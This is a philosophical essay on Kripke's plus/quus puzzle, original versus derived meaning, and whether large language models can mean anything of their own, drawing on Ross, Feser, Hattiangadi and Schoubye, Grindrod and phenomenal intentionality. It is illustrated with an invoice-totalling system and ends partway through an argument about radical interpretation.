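When a pocket calculator shows 125, the figure means one hundred and twenty-five because the manufacturer designed the display for people who read numerals that way. The figure has derived meaning, which a thing has because of the intentions of others. Original meaning belongs to a thing in its own right. If Jones means addition by "+", her meaning is original because it does not depend on someone else having intended her to mean it.

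Kripke's argument about machines does not threaten derived meaning. A calculator's answers mean something definite as long as the intentions behind it are definite. But those intentions have content too, and it cannot all come from further intentions. In *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Feser (2013) uses a scholastic argument to show where the series ends. A word or a barber's pole is also a physical object, which might have meant something else or nothing, so something has to connect it with its meaning. If every sign were like this, the explanation would never end. Feser thinks it ends with concepts, which have no nature apart from being about whatever they are about, and this is a form of primitivism about thought. Kripke's sceptic would reply that the explanation never does end, and that nobody has any original meaning from which other meaning could derive.

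### A program that nobody wrote

Engineers design a neural network, but they do not write down the rule it follows once trained. They write one program that multiplies and adds long lists of numbers, and another that adjusts the network's weights over many examples until its outputs score well on a measure called the training objective. This process produces the procedure that leads from an instruction and a batch of invoices to a total. Researchers can sometimes find circuits inside a network that carry out a recognisable calculation, but when an output departs from that calculation, they still need a standard to call it a mistake.

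Kripke's question is easy to answer for a chip's arithmetic but not for a network's answers. If a chip multiplies two numbers wrongly, it has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because its designers intended it to multiply. But a network can output the wrong total even though every multiplication was correct. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero note in *On malfunctioning software* (2014) that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the abstraction used to analyse it. They define a dysfunction as a case where an artefact does not, or cannot, do what it is supposed to do, but it is hard to say what a network is supposed to do when it produces an answer.

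The developer's specification, the training objective and the user's intention could each supply the standard, and they can disagree. Suppose the specification for the invoice system defines a daily total as the amount billed, before any credits. Training rewarded the system for matching old ledgers, in which clerks had carelessly entered credit notes as ordinary invoices. The bookkeeper intends the total to be the sum of the invoices minus any credit notes. The system reports 650 for a batch containing invoices for 400 and 250 and a credit note for 50.

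| Standard | Correct total | Is 650 an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's specification | 650 | No |
| Training objective | 700 | Yes, it is 50 too low |
| Bookkeeper's intention | 600 | Yes, it is 50 too high |

Nothing inside the system makes one of these the real standard. A court might go by the specification if it is part of the contract, and the bookkeeper has good reason to go by what she meant.

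The specification has authority only because people adopt it. *Computational Intention*, a paper on program correctness, distinguishes the content of a specification from the act of taking it as one. The usual definition of the greatest common divisor, for example, only describes a relation between three numbers. It becomes a specification when someone uses it to judge whether a program is correct. The bookkeeper's intention is the obvious standard for whether the system did what she asked, but it is a fact about her. If her intention is what makes the report of 650 wrong, the report has only derived meaning.

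One could argue that the training objective fixes what a network computes, since it shaped the network much as natural selection shaped the brain. Some philosophers hold that evolution fixes what a brain state represents. Feser borrows an objection to this view from Hilary Putnam. Suppose some structure evolved in dogs' brains because it helped them to get meat. A dog would be just as satisfied and well nourished by a vegetable product that looks, smells and tastes like meat. One could equally say that the structure evolved because it signals something edible with that smell and taste, so its evolutionary history does not settle whether it represents meat.

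Training has a similar problem. If the training batches had contained no credit notes, the objective would have favoured readings A and B equally. Developers can fix this by adding credit notes to the examples, though nobody can make a similar fix to evolution. But no training example can separate A from C, just as no test batch can. Boghossian similarly argues that evolution could hardly select for what creatures are disposed to do with numbers they can never take in. The ledgers also show that people do not treat the objective as final. The developers would call the clerks' entries a flaw in the data, judging the objective by what they had intended it to achieve.

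### Ross and Feser on determinate thought

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, draws a much stronger conclusion than Kripke does. Feser, who defends him, gives the argument this form:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking is the thinking people do in arithmetic and logic, although Ross believes that the argument extends to all thinking. A process is determinate in this sense if it carries out one function and excludes every incompatible one, which has nothing to do with causal determinism. If everything a machine does is a physical process, then no machine does any formal thinking. Ross accepts this: "The machine adds the way puppets walk." A calculator can be more reliable than a person without really adding, just as a flight simulator can train a pilot who never leaves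 the ground. Kripke's sceptic says there is no fact about which function a machine computes. Ross infers that the machine computes none of them, because real adding would exclude quus.

Ross begins his case for the first premise with valid reasoning, which has a form that can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. If someone's thought were indeterminate between such a form and a defective one, it would not be valid reasoning. He adds that denying the premise is self-defeating, because people who say that we only approximate addition must have addition itself in mind as what we fall short of.

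Wein (2013), in *Purity of form and function*, sees no good reason to think that logical thinking needs "pure forms" of this kind, and complains that Ross hardly explains them. Another possible objection comes from Robert Pasnau's criticism of Aquinas. A thought about a red car is not a red thought, so perhaps a thought about a determinate function need not be determinate either. Feser answers that Ross argues separately that the thinking is determinate, rather than inferring it from the determinacy of the function.

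Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, Peter Dillard has suggested that people can count as adding if what they say does not provoke blank stares or other "bizarreness reactions". Feser (2017), in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought*, replies that beginners in logic find some valid arguments bizarre and accept invalid ones. Such reactions are also as open to interpretation as words are.

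That refutes Dillard's suggestion, but the charge of self-defeat is less secure. If "+" is indeterminate among addition and all the functions that agree with it in every accessible case, then 68 + 57 is 125 on each of these readings, while quus, as Kripke first defined it, gives 5. So one can truly say that addition and quus differ without settling exactly which function "+" stands for. Ross would no doubt insist that this thought must be determinate too. In any case, a primitivist who holds that Jones determinately means addition already accepts the first premise in Jones's case.

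Ross supports the second premise by arguing that no list of outputs excludes every rival function. One rival gives the sum until 10^40 years have passed and the sum plus one afterwards. Even an infinite list might not be enough, since two functions can agree for all even numbers and differ for odd ones. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, also denies that a physical system carries out a procedure in its own right, and says observers ascribe the procedure to it. A defender of dispositions will object that what the machine would do matters, not just what it does. The finitude argument answers that objection for quus-like readings such as C, but not for B.

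Dillard has attacked this premise too. According to Feser, Dillard's *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) argued that a computer's "and" circuits plainly differ from its "or" circuits. Feser answers with Kripke's point that only the designer's intentions distinguish a working "and" gate from a faulty gate of another kind. Dillard later used an example from biology. In mitosis, a cell divides and each new nucleus gets a copy of its chromosomes. "Schmitosis" is the same up to some enormous number of divisions, after which the nuclei get entirely different chromosomes. Everything that cells ever do may fit both descriptions, but Dillard holds that they do undergo mitosis and that the process is entirely physical.

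Feser replies that mitosis is not a parallel case because it has no semantic content. This narrows the premise to the claim that physical processes have no determinate meaning, so Ross needs a reason why adding, unlike undergoing mitosis, could not be a definite physical condition. He accepts that there are definite natural structures, such as benzene rings, but says that a description of them has to include the kind of matter involved. A description of addition does not, since if addition were identical with the turning of gears, no electronic device could add. This shows that adding is not one particular mechanism, but it leaves open the possibility that a mechanism could guarantee that something is adding, which is all that supervenience requires. To rule that out, Ross would need something like Boghossian's argument, which relies on the intuition that finite dispositions could not single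 out addition.

### Brains as physical systems

Neurons are as physical as transistors, so if the second premise is true, it is true of brains, and Kripke's argument about malfunction applies to brains too. With a calculator, we can at least appeal to the program its designer intended. Burgess points out that no human designed the brain, and that if a god did, most of us have had no revelation about which program he intended. Brian Leftow has suggested that the brain's physical surroundings might supply the content it lacks. Feser replies that the same question arises for the larger system, and that even if this system includes the whole physical universe, nothing in it settles whether a person's next answer expresses addition or is a malfunction in a system that computes quus.

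Anyone who uses this argument against machines therefore has to explain why it doesn't also apply to people. Ross and Feser say that people are not wholly physical. Feser, following Aquinas, holds that brain activity is never sufficient for thought but is normally necessary, so we should expect brain damage to impair thinking. He also holds that a computer is an artefact that gets its functions from outside, while an organism has its functions by nature.

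The position is consistent, but the case against machines now rests on this distinction between artefacts and organisms, which comes from Aristotle's metaphysics rather than the puzzle about plus and quus. If people can think determinately because something besides physical processes is at work in them, the indeterminacy of physical processes shows that machines don't think only if nothing else is at work in machines, and that needs a separate argument. The distinction is also harder to apply to a trained network, since nobody imposed its procedure on it, although Feser could answer that its builders and users still give it whatever function it has.

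A materialist will reply that people are wholly physical and mean things determinately, so some physical systems do, and the second premise is false. Primitivists can agree that it is false without believing that meaning reduces to anything physical. Supervening primitivists, for example, hold that Jones's neurons do not explain the fact that she means addition, even if they and her surroundings guarantee it. The invoice system's circuits would not explain such a fact either, but since Jones can mean addition anyway, this is not evidence that the system means nothing. Nor is it evidence that the system means something, because the same is true of a pocket calculator's circuits.

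## Whether a language model could mean something of its own

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text, and modern chatbots run on such models. Suppose the company's invoice system also runs on one, so that the bookkeeper can instruct it in ordinary English. Could such a system mean A by "total"? Primitivism alone leaves this open, because it doesn't require a thing to be made of any particular material or to have any particular history before it can mean something.

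We cannot tell from a language model's circuits whether it means anything, because a complete description of them would leave out irreducible meaning whether or not the model had it. To decide, we need a further condition that ties meaning to something else, such as intentions or consciousness. A primitivist can accept either condition, because meaning can require something without being reducible to it. Winning a chess game, for example, requires an opponent but does not consist in having one.

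### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that what a language model prints has no literal meaning. They have two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

They support the first premise with examples about a speaker called Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" could mean the animal or the piece of sports equipment, and what she has said depends on which she intends. Suppose she thinks the thing in the window is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners naturally take her to have said that a cricket bat is stuck there, which is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helped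 to determine what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

Pronouns and adjectives work similarly. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" has at least four readings, depending on who was wearing whose glasses. If Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker means tall for his age, and false if she means tall for a human being. The bookkeeper's "total" resembles these cases, since she could have intended either A or B.

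So intentions can decide between meanings that a sentence already has. It doesn't follow that a word with a single meaning would lose it without an intention behind it. For that, Hattiangadi and Schoubye give a more general argument. Sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves. Conventions give them one, but conventions differ between communities. "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English, while in Canadian English a boot is footwear. A speaker therefore has to latch on to one set of conventions, which takes an intention and some beliefs about how others will understand her. (She can't mean just anything. Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to expect anyone to understand.)

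Small children can talk without thinking about conventions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that the attitudes can be implicit. Sita has an implicit belief about what "bat" means if she has a separate concept for each of its meanings, and these concepts model what the word contributes to the truth of a sentence. She has an implicit intention to say that the animal is in the window if her thought about the animal explains why she says the sentence. She doesn't have to be able to put any of this into words.

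### Tokens, vectors and training

The second premise depends on how language models work, and some of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claims about this are wrong or out of date.

A language model receives text as a series of numbers. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into short strings of characters, or tokens, and gives each a number. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges those that often occur together, so a tokeniser built on English will probably have a token for "ee" but none for "aa". Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that this process destroys information about which units have a meaning. But one can normally turn the numbers back into exactly the same text, so whatever information the text contained is still available to a network. People also recognise words from letters and speech sounds, which are not units of meaning either.

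Their more important claim is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. If so, nothing in the model could distinguish the two. This is true only of the first step. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, explains that fixed vectors were a limitation of older systems such as Word2vec, in which "bank" had a single vector for rivers and for finance. Today's models are transformers, a type of network that overcomes this limitation. A transformer looks up a fixed vector for each token and then replaces it, layer after layer, with a mixture that depends on the surrounding text. In simplified form, one such step is:

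new vector for "bat" = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each v comes from one token in the context, and the weights w add up to 1. A token gets more weight the better it matches "bat" on a measure the network learned in training. (In models that write from left to right, only "bat" itself and earlier tokens count.) So "bat" has one vector after "The cricketer dropped his" and another after "Out of the cave flew a". The effect shows up in translation. The French word for the animal is *chauve-souris* and the word for the cricketer's bat is *batte*, so the internal state of a model that reliably picks the right word must differ between the two cases.

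Researchers have also looked for such differences directly. Grindrod cites a 2019 study by Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick, who examined the vectors of an early transformer called BERT. They found information about parts of speech, about who did what to whom, and about which expressions refer to the same thing. A reader needs the last of these to understand the sentence about the red glasses. They trained a second, smaller network to detect each feature from the vectors alone, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. BERT is very small by current standards. Still, the claim that a model's vectors do not vary with context is false.

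Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because developers train models to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs a model has are about which tokens tend to occur together, and any implicit intention it has is to predict the next one. Grindrod replies that a training task does not limit what a system learns in order to perform it. Statistical analysis often recovers latent variables, hidden factors that explain a pattern in the data. In early vector systems, for example, "man" differs from "woman" in roughly the same direction and by the same distance as "king" differs from "queen", although nobody had labelled any word as masculine or feminine. Developers also now train models on more than prediction, rewarding them for programs that run and for correct mathematical answers, whether or not the wording resembles any existing text.

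Another argument against a model meaning anything of its own is that its answers depend partly on chance. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely one. Sita could word her answer in many ways and still express the same belief, whereas a model may give inconsistent answers to the same question. That difference is real, but an engineer can set the temperature to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token. It would be strange if changing this setting gave the model's words a meaning they lacked before.

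The remaining part of the second premise is more general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that even if a model had exactly one vector for each meaning, infinitely many interpretations of those vectors would still be possible. This is correct, but it repeats the sceptic's argument about Jones, which applies equally to patterns of nerve cells. They credit Sita with a concept of the flying mammal because something in her corresponds to the word and models its semantic properties. A quus-like interpretation would also fit that correspondence. If the possibility of such interpretations doesn't prevent Sita from having a definite concept, it doesn't prevent a model from having one either.

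The paper's conclusion that language models mean nothing gets no support from Hattiangadi's primitivist view that meaning and intentionality, the "aboutness" of thoughts, are as fundamental as the laws of physics. The paper never appeals to that view, and it describes implicit attitudes much as a reductionist would, in terms of internal units, correlations and causes. A reductionist could accept the whole argument, while a primitivist could reject it on the grounds that a model without the structure found in Sita might still have intentions, or that a model with it might not.

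### The English* test

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the book means, although the photocopier has no intentions. They suggest that a model's output similarly has a derived meaning, because training makes the model causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a thought experiment in which the community that produces the training data speaks English*, a language with the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings. Everything else about the texts stays the same, including how often each word occurs near every other. A model trained on them would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English. They conclude that training makes a model sensitive to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility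 itself.

It is difficult to change the meanings so much while keeping the texts the same, because what people write depends partly on what they see and believe. If "bat" meant piano, a community that still wrote that bats sleep upside down in caves would have to be badly mistaken about pianos. The test works better if the difference is small and remote. If "plus" in English* meant a quus-like function, the two communities could write exactly the same books, and most of what they wrote would be true in both languages.

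In this version, however, the test also applies to people. A child who grew up among speakers of English* would see and hear the same things as an English child, and might end up with the same brain. If she still means something by "plus", then a model's having the same weights in either community shows only that the weights alone do not determine what it means, not that it means nothing. Someone who thinks that meaning depends partly on a speaker's community already believes this, and a supervening primitivist can accept it.

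Some defenders of language models look for meaning entirely inside the model. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill appeal to conceptual role semantics, the theory that a word's meaning is the role its concept plays in reasoning. On this view, to mean "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer either one from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can have the same structure. An "and" gate outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, and the voltages need not stand for truth or for anything else. One can add that the same gate computes "or" if high voltage stands for "false" instead of "true". A primitivist would reject conceptual role semantics anyway, because it attempts the kind of reduction that primitivists think impossible.

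### Borrowed reference

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that listens in on conversations between people on land. Bender and Koller say it could learn to use the word "coconut" just as those people do, but would not know what the word means because it has never come across a coconut. They think language models are in the same position.

Semantic externalists reply that people constantly refer to things they have never come across. On their view, what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, a student named Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something false about Peano, because she got his name from people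 who use it for him. A language model gets its words from people too. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the words in its training data have histories of meaningful use, so they are not mere shapes.

Kripke, who did most to develop this picture of names, thought that a speaker must also intend to use a name as the people she got it from did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so she does not refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than an intention to belong to the linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can or cannot have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that such a general intention would not determine which sort of bat Sita is talking about.

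In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes that present models have no mental states but argues that their words still refer. On Koch's reading, Kripke requires speakers to intend to keep to a name's earlier use only because something has to connect later uses with earlier ones. People need this intention because they are free to give an old name to something new, such as a pet aardvark. A model is not free to do this, because its designers built it to continue the uses in its training data, and Koch thinks this secures the connection just as well.

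In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green doubts that models use words in "just the same way" as the texts they learned from, since they cannot, for example, look at a beach ball and call it red. He offers a simpler reason to think their outputs have meaning, based on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar, perhaps without understanding them. Green could say "Mbwa anabweka", Swahili for "the dog barks", knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb, and the words would still mean what they mean in Swahili. Dust that happened to settle in the shape of the same letters would contain no words. Language models are highly sensitive to grammar, so Green counts their outputs as words with their ordinary meanings.

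Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that a phatic act requires an intention. If a speaker of English coughs and the cough happens to sound like "go", she has not said "go". Koch also argues that a command of grammar cannot connect a name with its bearer. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody has it, he has not referred to that person. The second objection is strong. The first is weaker against Green, because a cough is an accident, while a model's sentence comes from a process that tracks grammar very closely.

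In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) want to remove from externalism the features that belong only to human beings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a mortgage applicant the score 550. Its designers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. Trained on other data, the same initial program could have rated people's political affiliation instead. So Cappelen and Dever look for the meaning of "550" in the system's history as well as in its present calculations. They also propose that a system can use a name to refer to the dominant causal source of the information it received in training.

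Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a boxer is the main source of what a model has learned under that name, the model will refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. This objection again assumes that the model has one fixed vector for each name. Their more serious objection is that effects do not in general represent their causes. The invoice system raises another difficulty, because addition is an abstract object and has no effects, as Boghossian pointed out about Jones. No causal source could therefore make "total" stand for the sum instead of a quus-like function.

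Grindrod does not think models have thoughts with content, at least as a result of learning to predict text. A model could learn to continue texts in an artificial language whose words stood for nothing. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest that later training, in which people reward true answers, could give a model the function of representing the world accurately. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage could determine whether a model has thoughts with content. "Marginal" was a fair description of this stage in most training when he wrote, but it has become less accurate as developers rely more on rewards.

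Grindrod argues that a model's words can have meaning anyway, because speakers of a language take part in a system that existed before them. One version of this argument uses Gareth Evans's theory of names, in which each name has a public body of information about its bearer. Producers, who know the bearer directly, can add to this information, while consumers only draw on it, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle". Grindrod regards language models as consumers of every name they use. However, Evans required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, partly to settle which meaning of an ambiguous name they are using. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later events, such as how a conversation continues, might settle the meaning instead.

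The other version uses Ruth Millikan's theory that words have meaning because of what their past uses did for speakers and hearers. English speakers keep using "bat" for the animal because doing so has helped them share information about bats. A bee's dance is about nectar because such dances have led other bees to nectar. Millikan does not require a speaker to have any particular thought when using a word. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand has not used words, because their past usefulness did not affect the shape of its trail. Grindrod argues that the past usefulness of words does affect what a language model writes, because the model produces a word on the basis of the factors that led people to use it.

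| Account | Where the output's meaning comes from | Original or derived | Whether a primitivist can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | How a community has used the word | Derived, unless the model has a slight intention of its own | Yes, if the community's meaning is primitive |
| Koch | A design that continues the uses in the training data | Derived from writers and designers | Yes |
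| Green | The language to which the words belong | Derived, since the model need not grasp it | Yes |
| Cappelen and Dever | Causal links to things outside the system | Original, since nobody's intentions have to lend it | Not as a theory of what meaning is, though perhaps as a theory of what a name picks out |
| Grindrod, following Evans | A public practice of using a name | Grindrod calls it non-derivative, but it depends on people who know the bearer | Yes, if those people's meaning is primitive |
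| Grindrod, following Millikan | What past uses of the word did for people | Original | No, because it explains meaning by function and history |

A primitivist can readily accept the accounts on which a model borrows its meaning, because they explain how meaning passes from one user to another, not how anyone came to mean something in the first place. These accounts also help with quus-like readings. If people determinately mean addition by "total", then the word in the system's report can mean addition too, and nothing in the machine has to exclude C. Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye leave room for something similar when they set aside cases where a model's use of "tall" depends on the user's prompt. Nearly all of the invoice system's use of words is like this, since every report answers an instruction from the bookkeeper.

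But she learns from this only what the word "total" in the report means, not whether the system took her instruction in sense A. A parrot that has picked up a Swahili sentence may utter real Swahili words without meaning anything by them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Boghossian, describes a disagreement about whether the content of thoughts explains the meaning of words or the other way round. If words come first, taking part in a language might be enough for a model to mean something itself, though Grindrod's consumers would then need to do more than store information about names. If thoughts come first, which fits Boghossian's view that only the contents of thoughts are primitive, borrowed words are not enough, and the system would need a thought with the content A.

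### What it is like to mean plus

Some philosophers think only a conscious being can have such a thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) defines phenomenal intentionality as aboutness grounded in consciousness, the subjective side of mental life. The phenomenal intentionality theory holds that this kind exists and that every other kind comes from it at least in part. In *Reply to Philip Woodward's Review of The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, Mendelovici (2019) holds that all original intentionality arises from consciousness, and that the experiences that produce it are, roughly, identical to the states that have the content. As Woodward puts the case in his review of her book, causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another.

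The theory need not be a form of primitivism. Katalin Farkas and Farid Masrour have each tried to explain how experience gets its content. Woodward (2018), in *Phenomenal intentionality*, argues that such reductions fail and that the aboutness of experience is primitive.

Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, works out what the theory implies about plus and quus, though he rejects the result. In his example, a man called Karl thinks that 68 plus 57 is 125. Many supporters of phenomenal intentionality say that besides hearing or picturing the words, Karl has a "cognitive experience" of understanding them, and that addition is part of the content of this experience. A deaf twin who thought in sign language would see and feel quite different things, but could have the same cognitive experience. Galen Strawson has said that this disposes of Kripke's problem.

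Pautz argues that such an experience cannot consist in Karl's dispositions to use "plus", because those dispositions also fit quus-like functions. The experience is not a state of Karl's brain either. An essential feature of the experience is that it is true only if 68 plus 57 is 125, but one could completely describe any brain state by saying which cells fire and when, without mentioning numbers. If one thing has an essential feature that another lacks, they are two different things. Pautz concludes that the experience must be a further fact, which depends on Karl's brain but does not reduce to it.

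This is primitivism about thought, which can take either of the two main forms. Pautz says laws would have to connect brain states with contents. If these laws hold necessarily, perfect duplicates must think the same thoughts, as in supervening primitivism. If the laws could have been different, a duplicate of Karl in a world with other laws could be thinking of quus, as independent primitivism allows.

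Pautz finds such laws very hard to believe. There would have to be an enormous number, one for each thought anyone could have. Each would be arbitrary, since no pattern of firing cells has more to do with addition than with a quus-like function. The laws would also have to explain why a thought about addition is precise and a thought about democracy is not, and Pautz thinks differences in how people use the words explain this better. Finally, if cognitive experiences are independent of the rest of the mind, they could fail to match it in absurd ways. Karl could see a rock flying at his head, feel afraid and duck, while having the cognitive experience of judging that only a large, stationary cube was in front of him.

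The complaint about arbitrary laws may not trouble primitivists much, because they already accept that some facts about meaning have no explanation. The example of the rock is harder to dismiss. Philip Goff and Uriah Kriegel accept that thoughts are independent in this way, while Michelle Montague and Charles Siewert hold that a thought requires suitable connections to perception, inference and action. This requirement rules out the thought about the cube, but it doesn't settle whether Karl means addition or a quus-like function, because his perceptions, inferences and actions would be the same either way.

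Goff also imagines a scientist, Mary, who knows everything physical going on inside a man's head as he hears and understands the word "plus". Goff thinks that she still could not tell whether the man experiences the word as meaning plus or quus, but that she would know if she had access to his experience. The first claim is plausible, since it resembles Kripke's argument about brains and machines. The second assumes that the man's experience contains something that distinguishes the two meanings.

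Kripke doubted that meaning addition could be an experience with its own distinctive quality. He imagined that Jones had a special headache whenever she thought of the plus sign, and asked how it would help her decide whether to answer 125 or 5 to "68 + 57". Boghossian also denies that any feeling separates meaning addition from meaning quus. A defender can reply that a cognitive experience, unlike a headache, needs no interpretation. But this describes what the experience would have to be like if it existed, and Jones can introspect to check whether it does. She may well notice a difference between understanding "68 + 57" and hearing it as noise, but it is much less clear that she notices anything that rules out quus-like functions.

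Pautz himself does not believe in cognitive experiences with such contents, and he gives consciousness a smaller role. In his view, Karl's sensory experiences have content of their own. Together with Karl's use of language and the naturalness of addition, they help to fix what else Karl thinks. The appeal to naturalness returns to David Lewis's proposal, and so it faces Boghossian's doubt that any notion of naturalness applies to functions.

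### A system whose consciousness is unknown

Nobody knows whether any AI system is conscious. If original meaning requires consciousness and the invoice system has none, it does not mean A, B or C, however well it handles credit notes. Its reports could still have derived meaning, the only kind a pocket calculator has.

If the system is conscious, it has met a requirement for meaning something of its own, but this doesn't settle what it means. It might have experiences but no thoughts about invoices. If Goff and Kriegel are right that thoughts are independent of the rest of the mind, it might even report 600 while thinking only about a cube. Laws of the sort Pautz describes might connect contents only with living tissue, or with a pattern of activity that a computer chip could share. Nobody has yet been able to state such a law, even for human beings. The lack of eyes and ears is no obstacle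 in itself if Karl's deaf twin can have the same cognitive experience as Karl, although those who tie thought closely to perception would disagree.

Uncertainty about consciousness also limits how confident anyone can be that the system means A. Let q be someone's confidence that original meaning requires consciousness, and c their confidence that the system is conscious, and suppose that neither bears on the other. Their confidence that the system means A in its own right should then be no higher than

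(1 − q) + q × c

Someone who is certain of the requirement and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the system is conscious can go no higher than 20 per cent. Someone who gives the same chance of consciousness but is only half convinced of the requirement can go up to 60 per cent. These are upper limits, not estimates, because the system might mean B or nothing at all.

Someone who accepts only the condition about intentions can investigate more easily, because implicit attitudes, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe them, are a matter of internal structure and of what causes what, which researchers can look for in a model. If researchers found in the invoice system a representation of the plain sum, credit notes included, that explained every total it reported, this would be good evidence, on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit intentions, that the system intended A and not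 B. A supporter of phenomenal intentionality could accept the finding and still ask whether there was anything it was like for the system to have that representation.

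## The argument that an AI's understanding could never be verified

Suppose that the invoice system does mean something of its own, and that it takes "total" in sense A, the plain sum with credit notes included, just as the bookkeeper intended. She would like to know this before she stops checking its reports. If meaning facts are primitive, a short argument suggests that neither she nor anyone else could ever find out:

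1. Facts about what an AI system means are primitive.
2. All the evidence that anyone can have about an AI system concerns its behaviour or its internal structure.
3. So this evidence is always compatible with rival meanings.
4. To verify what a system means, one needs evidence that is incompatible with the rivals.
5. So nobody can verify what an AI system means.

The conclusion is that an AI's understanding could not be verified, even in principle. Longer tests and better instruments would not help, because they would only provide more evidence about its behaviour and structure.

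Premise 2 is too narrow, since what a word means can depend on its history and on the speaker's surroundings. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a fuller list of evidence. It describes a project called computational interpretation, which aims to work out a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that a batch contains a credit note or intending to report a sum, from computational facts about the system and relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, weights, inputs, outputs, history and activations (the numbers that pass through it while it handles a particular input). It is hard to think of anything else a researcher could examine. If asked what it meant, the system would only produce another output, in words that also have rival readings.

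### Mary and Karl

The strongest support for the argument comes from a thought experiment about a human being. In 1974 David Lewis asked how the facts about a man called Karl, described without mentioning belief or meaning, determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Philosophers call working this out radical interpretation. In *The Impossibility of Radical Interpretation*, Hattiangadi gives the task to Mary, an ideally rational being who knows every non-semantic fact about Karl. These facts include his evolutionary history, his nervous system, his lifetime of experiences, his relations to other people and to his environment, and everything he does or would do. (Goff's Mary knows only what goes on inside a man's head.) In another version, Hattiangadi also gives the interpreter every truth about what experience is like.

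Nobody will ever know as much about the invoice system as Mary knows about Karl, so if even she cannot deduce what Karl means, the bookkeeper cannot deduce what the system means.

Infinitely many interpretations of Karl are logically possible, so Mary needs a way to choose. The usual proposal is that she can rely on constraints, which are principles she knows by reflection alone that favour some interpretations over others. Charity favours interpretations that make Karl's beliefs reasonable and mostly true. Compositionality favours those on which a sentence's meaning comes from the meanings of its words and how they are combined. Naturalness favours those on which his words stand for things that really are alike, such as pieces of gold, rather than arbitrary collections.

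According to Hattiangadi, each constraint leads Mary to wrong interpretations if she uses it alone. Karl is neither perfectly rational nor omniscient, so some incorrect interpretation makes him seem more sensible than he is, and charity would have Mary choose it. When Smith forgets to carry, charity would have Mary interpret her as meaning an odd function without carrying, since that makes her answers right. Compositionality fails when Karl says that someone has kicked the bucket, because the interpretation on which he is talking about a bucket is more compositional than the correct one. Naturalness fails when he calls unwanted plants "weeds", because many botanical groups are more natural than the one he means.

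A constraint can also fail by supporting competing interpretations equally. Charity cannot distinguish addition from the quus-like functions, because Jones's answers to accessible sums are equally correct on either interpretation.

### Combining the constraints

Hattiangadi argues that Mary has no acceptable way to use all the constraints together to choose the interpretation that does best overall. To show this, Hattiangadi treats each constraint as a voter who ranks the interpretations from best to worst, with ties allowed, and then applies a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

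Suppose Karl often says that whales are fish, and has once or twice said that a lobster is not a fish. He uses "jellyfish", "starfish" and "shellfish" as other people do, and he uses "fishbone" for the bones of herring and cod but never for whale bones. He means fish by "fish" and is wrong about whales. Mary doesn't know this yet, and is considering whether he means only fish, fish and whales, or all animals that live in water.

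| Constraint | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Fish and whales | All water animals | Fish only |
| Compositionality | All water animals | Fish only | Fish and whales |
| Naturalness | Fish only | Fish and whales | All water animals |

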